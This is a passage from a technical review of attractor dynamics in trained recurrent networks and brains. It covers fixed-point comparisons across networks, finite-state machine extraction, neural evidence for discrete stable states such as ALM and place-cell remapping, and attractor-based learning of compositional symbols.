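### Whether separately trained networks agree

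Studying a single network would reveal little about how a task is generally solved if each training run produced different attractors. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues made the largest direct comparison of fixed points in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, including the three-bit memory, varying the design, size, activation function and random starting weights. For the memory task, they drew a graph of each network's fixed points, with arrows showing where the state went after a small push. The arrangement of the activity differed systematically between designs, but the graphs were very similar.

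That agreement is slightly weaker than it looks because they discarded networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. The discarded networks were fewer than 10% of the total, but they were the clearest cases of disagreement. Ságodi and colleagues, who did not require equal numbers, found that networks trained on circular variables shared a ring of slowly changing states, but the fixed points on it varied widely. Individual fixed points are therefore more likely to match across networks when the task requires remembering a fixed set of discrete values.

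*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports several tasks on which networks with identical training settings developed qualitatively different solutions. The statement in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) that networks trained on the same task converge to dynamically equivalent solutions is therefore too strong as a general rule. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied what affects the amount of variation, using 3,400 networks and four tasks. Harder versions of a task, such as remembering more bits, made the networks' activity more alike and their weights less alike. Larger networks were more alike in both respects, provided that training changed their internal representations to the same degree. Their measure compares how activity unfolds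 over time, so two networks can score as similar without having identical fixed points.

A more serious challenge is that the three-bit task may not require stable points. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, first trained a standard network, which developed the usual cube. They then trained a second network, penalizing it if its activity, excluding the part that drives the outputs, could linearly predict the first network's activity. They trained a third with a penalty for resembling either of the others.

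The second network had no fixed points that held the eight outputs in place. The third had an unstable fixed point at each corner. In both, the activity kept oscillating while the outputs stayed close to the correct values. Their outputs were slightly less clean than the standard network's, although the third network did better than the standard ones when noise was high. A network can therefore remember three bits correctly without having eight stable points, and a search for fixed points alone could miss how it stores them.

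These solutions appeared only under a penalty designed to produce them, so ordinary training still tends to produce the cube. The training method may be part of the reason. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) analysed a linear network that receives a brief pulse and must reproduce its size after a delay. If the goal is to keep the weights small, the best solution for all but short delays is a single direction in which activity persists, much like a line attractor. If the goal is to keep total activity low, a better solution passes the signal along a chain of stages and amplifies it just in time for the output. Lengthening the chain can make total activity arbitrarily small, but the chain needs large weights and is very sensitive to noise.

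Standard training favours small weights, so it favours persistent states even when other solutions would pass the same test. Finding attractors in an artificial network trained on an animal's task is therefore only modest evidence that the animal's brain uses them, because brains are under different constraints. The noise result is some evidence that brains do use attractors, since brains are noisy and the solutions with the lowest activity cope badly with noise.

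### Extracting finite-state machines

We can also describe a trained network by replacing it with a finite-state machine, which has a limited set of states and a table giving the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. For example, a machine that checks whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s needs two states, "even" and "odd". Each 1 switches the state, and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

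Researchers have extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks since the early 1990s. They run the network on many strings and record its state after each symbol. They then group nearby states into clusters, either with a clustering program or by dividing each unit's range into intervals. For every cluster and symbol, they record in a table which cluster the network enters next. If one symbol leads from the same cluster to two different ones, they split that cluster and repeat the process. Finally, they merge clusters that lead to the same outputs for every possible continuation and test the table on new strings.

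A machine that predicts the network's answers is a useful summary of its behaviour. It does not show that the clusters are attractors, as a single unit with no bistability at all can demonstrate. Let the unit receive a symbol s of +1 or −1 at each step and update by

h → h/3 + 2s/3

After a +1, h lies between 0.33 and 1, and after a −1 it lies between −1 and −0.33. The gap between these ranges stays empty as long as symbols keep arriving. Each range also splits into two. For example, h is above 0.77 if the last two symbols were both +1, and below 0.56 if they were −1 and then +1. A clustering program could find two, four or eight well-separated groups, and the resulting machines would correctly record the last one, two or three symbols.

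Yet the unit has only one attractor. When the symbols stop (s = 0), h shrinks to a third of its value at each step and approaches 0 from any starting point. The clusters come entirely from the separate input symbols and the rate at which h decays. Even an untrained network with small weights can produce such clusters.

To tell the cases apart, researchers can hold the input at a neutral value and watch whether the clusters stay separate, or push the state into a gap between clusters and see whether it returns to one. If no neutral input exists, they can repeat a symbol that should leave the machine's state unchanged, such as 0 in the even-or-odd task. They can also test longer strings, because a network that counts with a graded activity value will keep producing new clusters as the counts rise, while a network with a fixed set of attractors will not.

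### Training networks to have attractors

Instead of hoping that attractors will emerge, a designer can build them into the network or its training. Richard Zemel and Michael Mozer's *Localist Attractor Networks* (2001) gives each attractor its own unit, with a centre w_i and a strength π_i. The network compares its current state y with every centre and assigns each one a weight proportional to

π_i e^(−|y − w_i|²/2σ²)

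The state then moves to a blend of the input and the weighted average of the centres. The width σ shrinks as the state approaches one centre, so the competition becomes sharper. If all the centres have the same length and strength, the weights in the average equal those of the softmax update with β = 1/σ². Placing attractors this way is much easier than finding suitable pairwise weights, and it largely avoids spurious states. However, the designer must decide in advance how many items there are, and attractors close together can still merge.

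In *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), Mozer, Denis Kazakov and Robert Lindsey instead let the task determine where the attractors should be. After each item in a sequence, their recurrent network passes its state to a second network, which settles for several steps and returns a cleaned-up version. The usual error signal trains the main network, while a separate one trains the second network to take noisy copies of states the main network has visited and recover the originals.

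This design outperformed an ordinary recurrent network on a range of sequence tasks. It also outperformed a version with the same settling step but no training on noisy copies, so the extra computation does not explain the whole gain. Removing noise is especially useful in tasks such as even-or-odd, where a small error can grow over the sequence and reverse the answer.

The idea has recently produced much larger gains on puzzles. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) trained networks to solve hard Sudoku grids and find the shortest path through mazes. The network repeatedly applies the same small block of layers to its internal state, with the puzzle available as input at every step, and then translates the final state into an answer. The aim is for the correct solution to be an attractor, a term the paper uses somewhat loosely to include a small region in which the state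 keeps moving.

A feedforward network with 42 separate blocks learned 94% of its training Sudokus but solved only 2.6% of new ones. Two blocks repeated 21 times solved 32.6% of new ones with about a twentieth as many parameters. Longer runs helped once training corrected the network at intervals, updating the weights after each segment of the run. Two further changes made correct attractors easier to reach. Random starting states exposed the network to more of its state space during training, and a little noise at each step helped keep it from settling too early in a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of new puzzles with every entry correct, and each row after the second adds to the method in the row above.

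| Version | Sudoku | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Repeated blocks, fixed starting state | 84.8 | 44.9 |
| Random starting states in training | 86.0 | 68.6 |
| Noise at each step in training | 86.4 | 82.2 |
| 64 rounds of updates instead of 16 | 93.0 | 88.9 |
| 128 runs from different starting states | 99.8 | 93.0 |

The system chooses an answer from the 128 runs without knowing the solution, by picking the run whose state is changing least at the end. It measures this change with the residual r = |f(z) − z|, where z is the state and f(z) is the state after one more update, so r serves the same purpose as q in the search for fixed points.

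A simple argument shows what a small residual guarantees. Suppose that z* is a fixed point and that each update shrinks differences between nearby states to at most a fraction L of their size. The distance from z to z* is then at most r + L|z − z*|, which rearranges to

|z − z*| ≤ r/(1 − L)

If L = 0.9 and r = 0.01, the state is within 0.1 of the fixed point z*. This bound holds whether z* translates into the right grid or a wrong one. Huang and colleagues therefore note that a low residual near a spurious attractor shows only that the state has converged, and the answer may still be wrong.

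They ran 256 Sudokus from 512 starting states each. For some puzzles, no run reached a correct attractor, and others had both correct and incorrect attractors. In the version trained without random starts and noise, picking the most settled run could give worse results than taking a majority vote, because some of the most settled runs had reached wrong answers. When training included both, picking the most settled run matched or beat the vote.

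## Evidence from the brain for discrete stable states

Sussillo and Barak's search for fixed points needs the network's equations, which nobody has for a real brain. Neuroscientists can record only some of the neurons in a circuit, and the circuit keeps receiving input from the rest of the brain. They therefore have to infer the circuit's stable states from how its activity behaves, preferably after disturbing it.

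### What would count as evidence

For a brain circuit, the most useful of the five tests are whether activity persists after the input ends and how it responds to a push. If the circuit has discrete stable states, its activity should return to the original state after a small push and settle into a different one after a larger push. A matching change in the animal's behaviour is also evidence that later processing uses the new state.

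Separate clusters in a recording are much weaker evidence. *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making* describes mice that heard a tone signalling whether to lick when something touched a whisker. After the "go" tone, activity in two frontal areas settled within about 200 milliseconds into an apparent fixed point, while activity in three sensory areas looped back to near its starting point. An attractor in the frontal areas would produce this, but so would a steady signal from elsewhere throughout the delay.

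Silencing a brain area also doesn't establish whether its activity settles into discrete stable states. In *Anterior lateral motor cortex enables contextual decision-making*, silencing ALM, a frontal area that plans licking, badly impaired mice that had to remember an earlier smell. The mice needed the activity in ALM, but they would have needed it just as much if it had been a continuous attractor or a passing sequence.

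### A circuit for choosing between two actions

The standard model of how attractors could produce a choice comes from *Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits* (Wang, 2002). The model simulates an experiment in which a monkey watches moving dots and reports with an eye movement whether they drift left or right. Most of the dots move at random, and the percentage that move together, called the coherence, determines the strength of the evidence.

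The circuit has two groups of excitatory neurons, A and B, one for each direction. Neurons within a group excite one another. Both groups also excite a shared pool of inhibitory neurons, which suppresses both groups. If A becomes slightly more active than B, it excites itself more and suppresses B through the shared pool, so B excites itself less. The circuit ends with A firing at about 20 Hz and B at about 3 Hz, or the reverse, and it stays there after the dots disappear. It can also rest with neither group active. When the dots appeared for only 200 milliseconds, it often returned to that resting state without settling on a direction.

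At zero coherence, the two groups fired at similar rates for several hundred milliseconds before one began firing faster than the other. Each group won about half of the 1,000 simulated trials. Removing the random fluctuations from the stimulus had almost no effect, because most of the randomness came from background activity inside the simulated brain.

A circuit that amplifies small differences might be expected to commit at once, before it has gathered much evidence. Wang's doesn't, because its self-excitation is slow. It passes mainly through NMDA receptors, whose currents take about 100 milliseconds to fade, and the feedback stretches this time further. As long as the difference between the two groups is small, it decays with a time constant of

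τ_eff = τ_syn / (1 − w)

where τ_syn is the 100 milliseconds and w is the strength of the feedback. With w = 0.95, the time constant is 2 seconds. This is the self-exciting unit again, just below its bifurcation, where the feedback cancels nearly all of the leak. With only fast receptors the circuit still had attractors, but it fell into one of them almost immediately and added up evidence for no more than tens of milliseconds.

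Wang then reversed the evidence partway through a trial. Without a reversal, the circuit chose A 72% of the time at a coherence of 6.4% in favour of A. An early reversal cut this to as little as 28%. Later reversals had less effect, and after about 700 milliseconds a reversal of the same strength had none. But if the coherence of the new evidence exceeded 70 to 80%, the decision always changed, even a second into the trial. Once the dots had gone, the winning population's firing rate did not depend on how strong the evidence had been, so the stored state recorded only the choice.

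This behavior depends on the right amount of self-excitation. When Wang weakened the connections within each group by about a sixth, the circuit lost the memory and could no longer make a choice at low coherence. Strengthening them by about 6% made the circuit commit too early, and accuracy at 6.4% coherence fell from 72% to 60%. In a version with these stronger connections, making B's connections 5% weaker than A's made A win 74% of trials with no evidence. *A recurrent network mechanism of time integration in perceptual decisions* (2006) later reduced the circuit to two variables and confirmed that slow receptors made the gradual accumulation robust.

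The simulation reproduced the accuracy of trained monkeys and the slow build-up of firing in LIP, an area of the parietal cortex. This shows that such a circuit could produce both, but it is weak evidence that LIP contains one. Leor Katz and colleagues silenced LIP in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016) and found no measurable effect on monkeys' choices.

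Discrete states may instead appear after the animal has weighed the evidence. In *Rat Prefrontal Cortex Inactivations during Decision Making*, Piet, Erlich and colleagues (2019) modelled earlier experiments in which silencing a frontal area on one side of the brain biased rats towards one choice, by an amount that didn't depend on the stimulus. They set up networks with two competing nodes to accumulate evidence, to sort it into categories, or to remember a decision already made, and only the memory version explained the bias.

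### Disturbing a mouse's memory of its choice

Hidehiko Inagaki, Karel Svoboda and colleagues tested for discrete attractors directly in *Discrete attractor dynamics underlies persistent activity in the frontal cortex* (2019). A mouse heard a sound that indicated whether to lick left or right, waited through a short delay, and then licked. Neurons in ALM stayed active during the delay. The researchers wanted to know what sustained this activity, since an input normally affects a neuron's output for only about 20 milliseconds, according to the Simons Foundation's article on the work, *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019).

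Inagaki and colleagues found no sign that individual neurons prolonged their own activity independently of the network. They recorded from inside individual cells while injecting current. The cells responded no more slowly during the delay than at other times, and they fired no more bursts.

The remaining explanation was the network, which could have either a continuous attractor or two discrete ones. Noise accumulates along a continuous attractor, so activity on different trials should spread out as the delay goes on. With two discrete attractors, activity on trials for the same side should converge, and it did. This supports discrete attractors but is not conclusive, because a strengthening input from another area could also make trials more alike.

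In a stronger test, the experimenters briefly disturbed ALM during the delay with light, which can activate neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein. The activity then moved back to one of the two end points, usually the one for the planned side. Occasionally it moved to the other, and the mouse then licked the wrong way. On a continuous attractor, the effect of a disturbance along the line would have lasted.

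Those occasional errors are the most informative part of the result. They show that a disturbance can push ALM across the boundary between the two states, and that the circuits controlling the tongue act on whichever state ALM ends up in, even when the sound had indicated the opposite. This experiment satisfies more of the tests than any other in this section, but it covers only two actions in one task, so it doesn't show whether the brain can reuse the "left" state for another purpose.

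It is also less certain where the attractors are. *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, by Nuo Li, Kayvon Daie and colleagues (2016), reports that when they silenced this region in one hemisphere, its activity for the planned movement soon came back. When they silenced both hemispheres, it did not. The intact side had evidently restored the silenced one. A circuit that returns after a push may therefore be following an undisturbed partner, and in the intact brain the attractor is probably a property of the two hemispheres together. (After the researchers cut the connection between them, each could hold a plan by itself.)

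In *Attractor dynamics gate cortical information flow during decision-making* (2021), Arseny Finkelstein, Lorenzo Fontolan and colleagues trained mice to detect stimulation of their sensory cortex and respond after a delay. A distracting stimulus influenced the choice less the later it came, much like Wang's late reversals. The distracting signal still travelled through the cortex at full strength, but choice-related activity in motor cortex was harder to shift. In networks trained to reproduce the recordings, this happened because the two attractors had moved further apart.

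### Gradually changing a place

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. In a sufficiently different environment, the cells remap, meaning that some fall silent, others become active, and others fire in a new location. If each remembered environment is an attractor, slowly changing one environment into another should have little effect on the cells' firing at first and then switch them all to the new pattern together.

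Wills and colleagues (2005) tested for discrete stable states in rats. They first used a square box and a circular one that also differed in colour and texture, and by the end of the first day 48 of 52 cells fired differently in the two. They then built both shapes from the same flexible walls, so only the shape differed. Two of the six rats did not keep distinct firing patterns for the two shapes through these stages and were dropped from the experiment. The other four explored a series of octagons ranging from nearly square to equal-sided.

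Of 33 cells recorded, 28 switched abruptly from the square's pattern to the circle's. In one rat, almost all of the 17 cells that distinguished square from circle switched between the same two octagons. A cell could have switched at any of five steps, so if the cells had switched independently, the chance of all 17 switching at the same step would be 0.2¹⁶, or less than one in a hundred billion. In two of the rats, the switch came at a different shape when the experimenters repeated the series, and the cells again switched together, which fixed thresholds in individual cells can't explain.

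The calculation rules out the cells switching independently, but it does not prove that an attractor made them switch together. An abrupt change in an input shared by all the cells could do the same. Wills and colleagues thought this unlikely because nobody had seen remapping in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies most of the hippocampus's cortical input. But *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin* (Latuske, Kornienko and colleagues, 2018) describes later recordings in which entorhinal grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, shifted and rotated their patterns when the hippocampus switched maps between two rooms. Inhibiting part of the entorhinal cortex is enough to alter the place cells' map. These experiments did not use the octagons, so they do not establish where the switch in Wills's rats began.

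In the rat with the most recorded cells, activity in the nearly square octagons resembled the square's pattern within 10 seconds but kept becoming more similar to it for about two minutes. An attractor network made of neurons should settle far faster, and Wills and colleagues called the slow change surprising.

A few months later, Leutgeb, Leutgeb and colleagues (2005), in *Progressive Transformation of Hippocampal Neuronal Representations in “Morphed” Environments*, reported nearly the opposite. They too changed a square into a circle through intermediate shapes, but their cells changed gradually and at different points in the series. Latuske and colleagues list three differences between the experiments:

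- Wills's cells had separate maps for the two shapes. Leutgeb's mostly fired in the same places in both and changed only how strongly they fired.
- Wills's rats alternated between square and circle during training, while Leutgeb's met them in random order.
- Wills presented the intermediate shapes in mixed order, and Leutgeb moved through them step by step.

The first difference probably matters most. Solstad, Yousif and Sejnowski (2014), in *Place Cell Rate Remapping by CA3 Recurrent Collaterals*, simulated CA3, a part of the hippocampus with many recurrent connections. When the two stored patterns were nearly orthogonal, the whole network switched at once. When they overlapped heavily, different parts of the map switched at different points in the series. Averaging over all the cells then gave a smooth curve even though the network had attractors, so the same kind of circuit can produce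 both results.

Experience with the intermediate shapes also seems to matter. In mice that had rarely seen the intermediate versions of an environment, hippocampal activity kept one pattern up to a threshold, and then the cells switched together. In mice that had frequently seen them, the activity changed gradually. This makes sense if the hippocampus learns how many different environments there are. A rat that knows only squares and circles should treat an octagon as a poor example of one of them, but a rat that often sees octagons has no reason to treat them that way.

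The contrast between the two experiments may be exaggerated. *Hippocampal remapping as hidden state inference* points out that in Leutgeb's data, activity on two visits to the same shape could differ by half as much as the entire range across the series. With that much variation, it is hard to tell an abrupt change from a gradual one. Cells in both experiments also differed from one another, though to different degrees.

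In *A Signature of Attractor Dynamics in the CA3 Region of the Hippocampus*, Rennó-Costa, Lisman and Verschure (2014) argue from their simulations that an attractor network under continuous input need not switch sharply. They may be right, but then morphing is a poor test for attractors, because both abrupt and gradual change are compatible with them. We would have to look instead at how the activity changes over shorter times.

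In *Theta-paced flickering between place-cell maps in the hippocampus* (2011), Karel Jezek, Espen Henriksen and colleagues changed the lighting so that a rat was suddenly in what looked like another familiar environment. Activity in CA3 briefly flickered between the old map and the new one, without passing through blends of the two, before it settled on the new map. Often the whole set of active cells changed within about an eighth of a second. This fits two competing attractors better than it fits a gradual readjustment, although a flickering input could have the same effect.

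### Pictures and remembered objects

The inferotemporal cortex is the last stage of the visual pathway that identifies objects, and many of its neurons respond strongly to some pictures and weakly to others. In *Converging neuronal activity in inferior temporal cortex during the classification of morphed stimuli* (2009), Athena Akrami, Yan Liu and colleagues recorded from this area while monkeys sorted blends of two familiar pictures. They chose neurons that responded more strongly to one picture of the pair.

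The response peaked about 120 milliseconds after the picture appeared, when its size was roughly proportional to the preferred picture's share of the blend. Over the next few hundred milliseconds, the responses to blends closer to the preferred picture converged until they no longer depended on the exact mixture. Responses to blends closer to the other picture continued to vary with the mixture.

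The activity first reflected the mixture and then stopped reflecting it, which would not happen with a simple filter for one picture. A state moving into a basin should converge over time like this, and the paper's simulations reproduced the convergence with attractors and neurons that respond less as they fire. But the activity converged over only half of the range, and nobody disturbed it to see whether it would return. The convergence might also have come from feedback from the frontal cortex, if the picture was classified there first.

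Other neurons in the temporal lobe stay active after the picture has gone. Yasushi Miyashita and Han Soo Chang trained monkeys to remember computer-generated patterns, and in *Neuronal correlate of pictorial short-term memory in the primate temporal cortex* (1988) they reported neurons that fired throughout the delay after the monkeys saw particular patterns. Changing a pattern's size, colour, orientation or position made little difference to this activity, so the stored state seems to have represented the item rather than one view of it. In a companion experiment, Miyashita always showed the patterns in the same order during training. Neurons then tended to respond to patterns that had been neighbours in the sequence, even though these looked nothing alike, so the connections had evidently stored information about the order.

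However, seeing other pictures can disrupt this memory. In *Neural mechanisms of visual working memory in prefrontal cortex of the macaque* (1996), Earl Miller, Cynthia Erickson and Robert Desimone showed monkeys further pictures during the delay. Activity for the remembered picture generally survived in the prefrontal cortex but not in the inferotemporal cortex, where new pictures displaced it. If the inferotemporal states are attractors, ordinary visual input is strong enough to push the network out of them. These states could help to identify an object, but an animal would need another store to remember it while looking at something else.

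### Memory without discrete attractors

A sequence of changing activity can also hold a memory, without any single state lasting. *Choice-specific sequences in parietal cortex during a virtual-navigation decision task* (Christopher Harvey, Philip Coen and David Tank, 2012) describes recordings from the parietal cortex of mice running through a virtual maze. Each neuron was active only briefly, and the active neurons formed one sequence before a left turn and a different one before a right turn. An observer could tell from the activity at any moment which way the mouse would turn, although the activity kept changing.

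Such sequences do not need loops. Suppose that unit 2 drives unit 1 and nothing feeds back:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂

If unit 2 starts at 1 and unit 1 at 0, then x₁ = 10te^(−t). It rises to about 3.7 at t = 1 before it decays, even though the only attractor is at zero. The longer chains that Qian and Pehlevan analysed sustain a signal for longer in the same way.

Sequences and attractors can work together. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* fitted network models to recordings from ALM. The models amplified the incoming signal through a transient sequence of activity, which then settled into one of two attractors, one for each choice. Work on trained networks that the paper cites suggests that reliance on transients depends on whether the delay before the "go" signal is predictable. Networks that always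 have the same delay rely heavily on transients, since their state has to be right only when the signal arrives. An unpredictable delay favours stable points because the state has to be right throughout.

A memory might be stored in synapses rather than in ongoing activity. Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed in *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory* (2008) that firing leaves extra calcium in a neuron's outgoing synapses, which strengthens them for about a second. The neurons can then fall silent, and a later input that carries no information about the item restores the memory by reactivating the group with the strengthened synapses. If they are right, a lack of persistent firing doesn't prove that nothing was stored. The model still gives each item its own discrete group of strongly connected neurons. The silencing experiments count against this explanation for the mouse's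 lick. If strengthened synapses had held the choice, it should have had some chance of returning after brief silencing of both hemispheres.

For some quantities the evidence favours a continuous attractor. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, stimulated selected neurons in the hypothalamus of mice that were watching other mice fight. Pulses to neurons that contribute to the line moved the activity along it, and the effects of successive pulses added up and persisted. The effects of pulses in other directions faded quickly. If there had been two discrete attractors instead of a line, the effects of small steps along the line would have faded too.

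Even ALM, where Inagaki and colleagues found two end points, does not settle into discrete states in every task. In *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing*, mice learned when to lick, with delays that changed between blocks of trials. Activity in ALM and in the striatum, a deeper structure connected to it, ramped up until the lick. Briefly silencing ALM paused this ramp. Activity then returned to its earlier level and continued rising, so the lick was late by roughly the length of the interruption. Inhibiting the striatum moved the activity back to an earlier point on the ramp. ALM could return to any point on the ramp after being silenced, so recovery from a disturbance does not by itself imply a discrete attractor. The experimenter also has to disturb the activity from several starting points and check whether it ends in only a few states.

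Discrete attractors can also appear in memory for a continuous quantity. Panichello and colleagues (2019) found that when people and monkeys had to remember a colour, their reports drifted during the delay towards a few stable values. The drift reduced the effect of random noise, and it was stronger when there were more colours to remember. The evidence comes mainly from models fitted to these reports, so it doesn't locate the attractors in any circuit. If they exist, they resemble the stable points that Ságodi and colleagues found on their trained rings, which stopped the drift but didn't represent particular directions.

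## Learning stable states that act as symbols

The mice that Inagaki and colleagues tested needed only two stable states, one for each side they could lick. Language and arithmetic involve many thousands of separate items, most of them built from reusable parts. An attractor for "red square" would be of limited use if it shared nothing with the attractors for "red circle" and "blue square".

A symbol in Yang's sense must be decoupled from its sensory source, occupy one of a set of discrete states, and combine with other symbols by rules. These rules must let the same symbol fill different positions, as "dog" can be the subject or the object of a sentence.

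Attractors are obvious candidates for the discrete states. The survey *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (2018) discusses them as possible "proto-symbols", such as walking gaits. A body has only a few stable gaits, and other networks could respond to the gait as a whole instead of to every joint. Combining these states by rules is harder. *Generalization in Multimodal Language Learning from Simulation* (2021) points out that recombining familiar parts would require separate discrete codes for actions, objects and verbs, which a single attractor for a whole scene doesn't provide.

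### Choosing from a table

Most networks with discrete codes get them by a more direct method. In vector quantisation, the network has a table of vectors, called a codebook, and replaces its current state with the nearest entry. If the table contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), the state (0.6, 0.5) becomes (1, 0) and the state (0.5, 0.6) becomes (0, 1). An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) credits the vector-quantised autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, with showing that networks can learn reusable units this way without anyone labelling the symbols. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) uses a fixed grid instead of a learned table, rounding each coordinate to one of a few values. Three coordinates with 5, 5 and 4 levels give 100 codes. Similarly, language models sample each token, a word or part of a word, from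 a fixed vocabulary.

These methods work, but they assume the discreteness that a theory of symbols should explain. The program looks up the entry nearest to the state (0.6, 0.5), which is (1, 0), but nothing in the network moves the state towards it. It is not obvious what in a brain would do this lookup. The lookup also complicates training, because a small change to the state usually doesn't change which entry is chosen, and so provides no information about how to improve.

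Dynamics can help determine what goes in the table. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026), a system for planning robot movements, takes its codes from states in its recorded data. It still assigns a new state to a code by lookup, but bases the lookup on an estimate of how long a controller would need to get from one to the other. Two states that look alike but are hard to travel between can therefore receive different codes.

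### Settling instead of looking up

Nam, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete, compositional, and symbolic representations through attractor dynamics*, replaced the lookup with a state that settles into an attractor. They built on a proposal by Xu Ji and colleagues that basins of attraction could divide a continuous space into symbols. The description below follows the 2024 revision.

1. An encoder turns the input, such as an image, into a continuous starting state z₀.
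2. A small network calculates the mean and spread of a bell curve from the current state, and the model draws the next state from that curve. It does this 20 times, with a limit on how far the mean can move in one step.
3. Another network, the discretizer, reads the final state and adds tokens one at a time until it has a complete sequence. The tokens are arbitrary labels with no meaning at the start.
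4. Each possible sequence also has its own point in the state space. Training should turn these points into attractors.

The update in step 2 depends only on the current state, so the image has no influence once settling begins. If the state then stays near one point, the input cannot be holding it there, which is what the fourth test for discreteness requires.

Because the updates are noisy, one image can lead to several descriptions. A red square might end as "red", "square" or "red square". All of these are true, but some preserve more information, and the model should produce those more often. Nam and colleagues therefore train it to end at state z_T with sequence s in proportion to a reward:

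R = e^(−D) × P(s | z_T) × P(s)

D is the information about the input that is lost if only the sequence is kept. The second factor corrects for synonyms, so that a concept with ten names doesn't become ten times as likely as a concept with one. The third can favour short sequences, but in the experiments it was the same for every sequence. If two descriptions differ only in D, and the first has a D of 1 and the second a D of 3, the first should occur e² (about seven) times as often.

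### Learning tokens and their meanings together

The model can't learn which tokens describe an image until the tokens mean something, and the tokens acquire meaning only by describing images. Training solves this circular problem by alternating between two steps, a standard approach called expectation-maximisation.

In the E-step, the meanings of the sequences stay fixed, and the model learns to move the state and choose tokens so that each input gets a good description. In the M-step, the descriptions stay fixed, and the model changes their meanings by adjusting the encoder and the points that belong to the sequences. This is a bit like people labeling pictures with a bad dictionary, rewriting the dictionary to match how they used the words, and then labeling the pictures again.

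The E-step is difficult because there are so many possible descriptions. In the later image experiments, a description could contain up to 7 of 32 tokens. Ignoring order, that gives about 4.5 million combinations, and scoring them all for each image would take far too long. Hu, Malkin and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models*, had proposed avoiding this with a generative flow network, which builds its output in steps and learns to produce each result with a probability proportional to its score. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead tend to find one high-scoring result and keep producing it.

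A flow network treats probability like water running through pipes. Let F(z) be the amount that passes through state z. For any two successive states z and z′, the flow should satisfy

F(z) × P(z → z′) = F(z′) × P(z′ → z)

The first P is the ordinary update, and the second comes from an extra network that runs paths in reverse. Training reduces the mismatch between the two sides one step at a time, so it doesn't require adding up the scores of all 4.5 million combinations.

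The reverse network also helps explain why attractors form. It starts at the point for a sequence and moves outwards in small steps, so the point repels the state when time runs backwards. The forward update has to match these paths, so it learns to move the state towards the point.

Once basins exist, they make further learning harder because they can trap the state near a poor description before it reaches a better one, and a token that drops out of use is unlikely to return. Nam and colleagues countered both problems by replaying rare tokens more often and generating some paths backwards from chosen sequences.

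### Does settling improve the code?

In the first version of the paper, the simplest experiment used points in a plane that formed 16 clusters in a four-by-four grid. The model represented each point with two tokens, each with four possible values, so there were 16 possible sequences. Each sequence corresponded to a point in the plane, which began at a random position and was at the centre of a cluster after training. In one model, the first token gave the row and the second gave the column. The training did not specify rows and columns, although the two-token format matched a four-by-four grid.

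A harder experiment used dSprites, a set of computer-generated images each showing one simple shape. Nam and colleagues added colour and let the model use up to five tokens. They measured how accurately a linear classifier could recover each feature of the image from the tokens alone, and the table gives the percentage correct. "Simple compression" is a code of the same format made with a standard linear method, and "no settling" is a version in which the discretizer reads the starting state directly.

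| Feature | Chance | Simple compression | No settling | With settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 20.0 | 97.1 | 95.4 | 98.1 |
| Vertical position | 20.0 | 99.4 | 94.2 | 98.8 |
| Shape | 33.3 | 48.6 | 88.7 | 56.0 |
| Size | 16.7 | 27.9 | 40.2 | 43.1 |
| Colour | 14.3 | 14.3 | 92.9 | 69.2 |

Settling helped slightly with position and size, but it made the tokens much less informative about shape and colour. The high position scores mean little, since simple compression does just as well. This is the most direct test of what the attractors contribute to the code, and on the whole the results favour leaving them out. Nam and colleagues acknowledge the gap.

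### The 2024 experiments

The revision used a different reward, two new test sets, and five trained copies of each model. One set contained 128-bit patterns arranged in a tree, loosely modelled on biological classification. The root pattern is all 1s. Each branch inherits half of its parent's 1s, so six splits produce 64 kinds with two 1s each. Individual examples are noisy copies of these 64 patterns.

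The model described the patterns with 12 tokens in six pairs and could use at most one token from each pair. This restriction stops the model from using a separate token for every branch and pushes it to describe a kind by the series of splits that leads to it. Nam and colleagues give the number of possible sequences as 6³ = 216, but each pair offers three options (either token or neither), so six pairs allow 3⁶ = 729. The error should not affect the results.

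The other set was a new version of the coloured dSprites images, with seven colours, three shapes, six sizes and 16 approximate positions. Nam and colleagues compared their model with two others that learn discrete codes without labels. The first was a VQ-VAE, which they modified so that every token could depend on the whole image. The second was an emergent-communication model, in which a "speaker" network describes a target in tokens and a "listener" network has to pick it out from among 49 distractors.

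They also withheld some combinations of features during training, including all magenta ovals and all yellow shapes in one area. A model that has learned "magenta" and "oval" as separate parts should correctly describe its first magenta oval. The three models were mostly comparable on familiar inputs, but the attractor model did substantially better on the withheld images, and it generalised almost fully for withheld shapes. No model generalised perfectly.

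Another measure is the rank correlation between how many features two images share and how many tokens they share, where 1 is a perfect match. The attractor model scored 0.525, the VQ-VAE 0.314 and the emergent-communication model 0.156. Nam and colleagues warn that this measure can mislead. In four-digit binary, the consecutive numbers 7 (0111) and 8 (1000) differ in every digit, while 0 (0000) and 8 differ in only one.

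They therefore also built descriptions one feature at a time, adding the token that best conveyed "red", then the one that best conveyed "square", and so on. For familiar inputs, these descriptions were about as accurate as the model's own, as expected from a code made of reusable parts.

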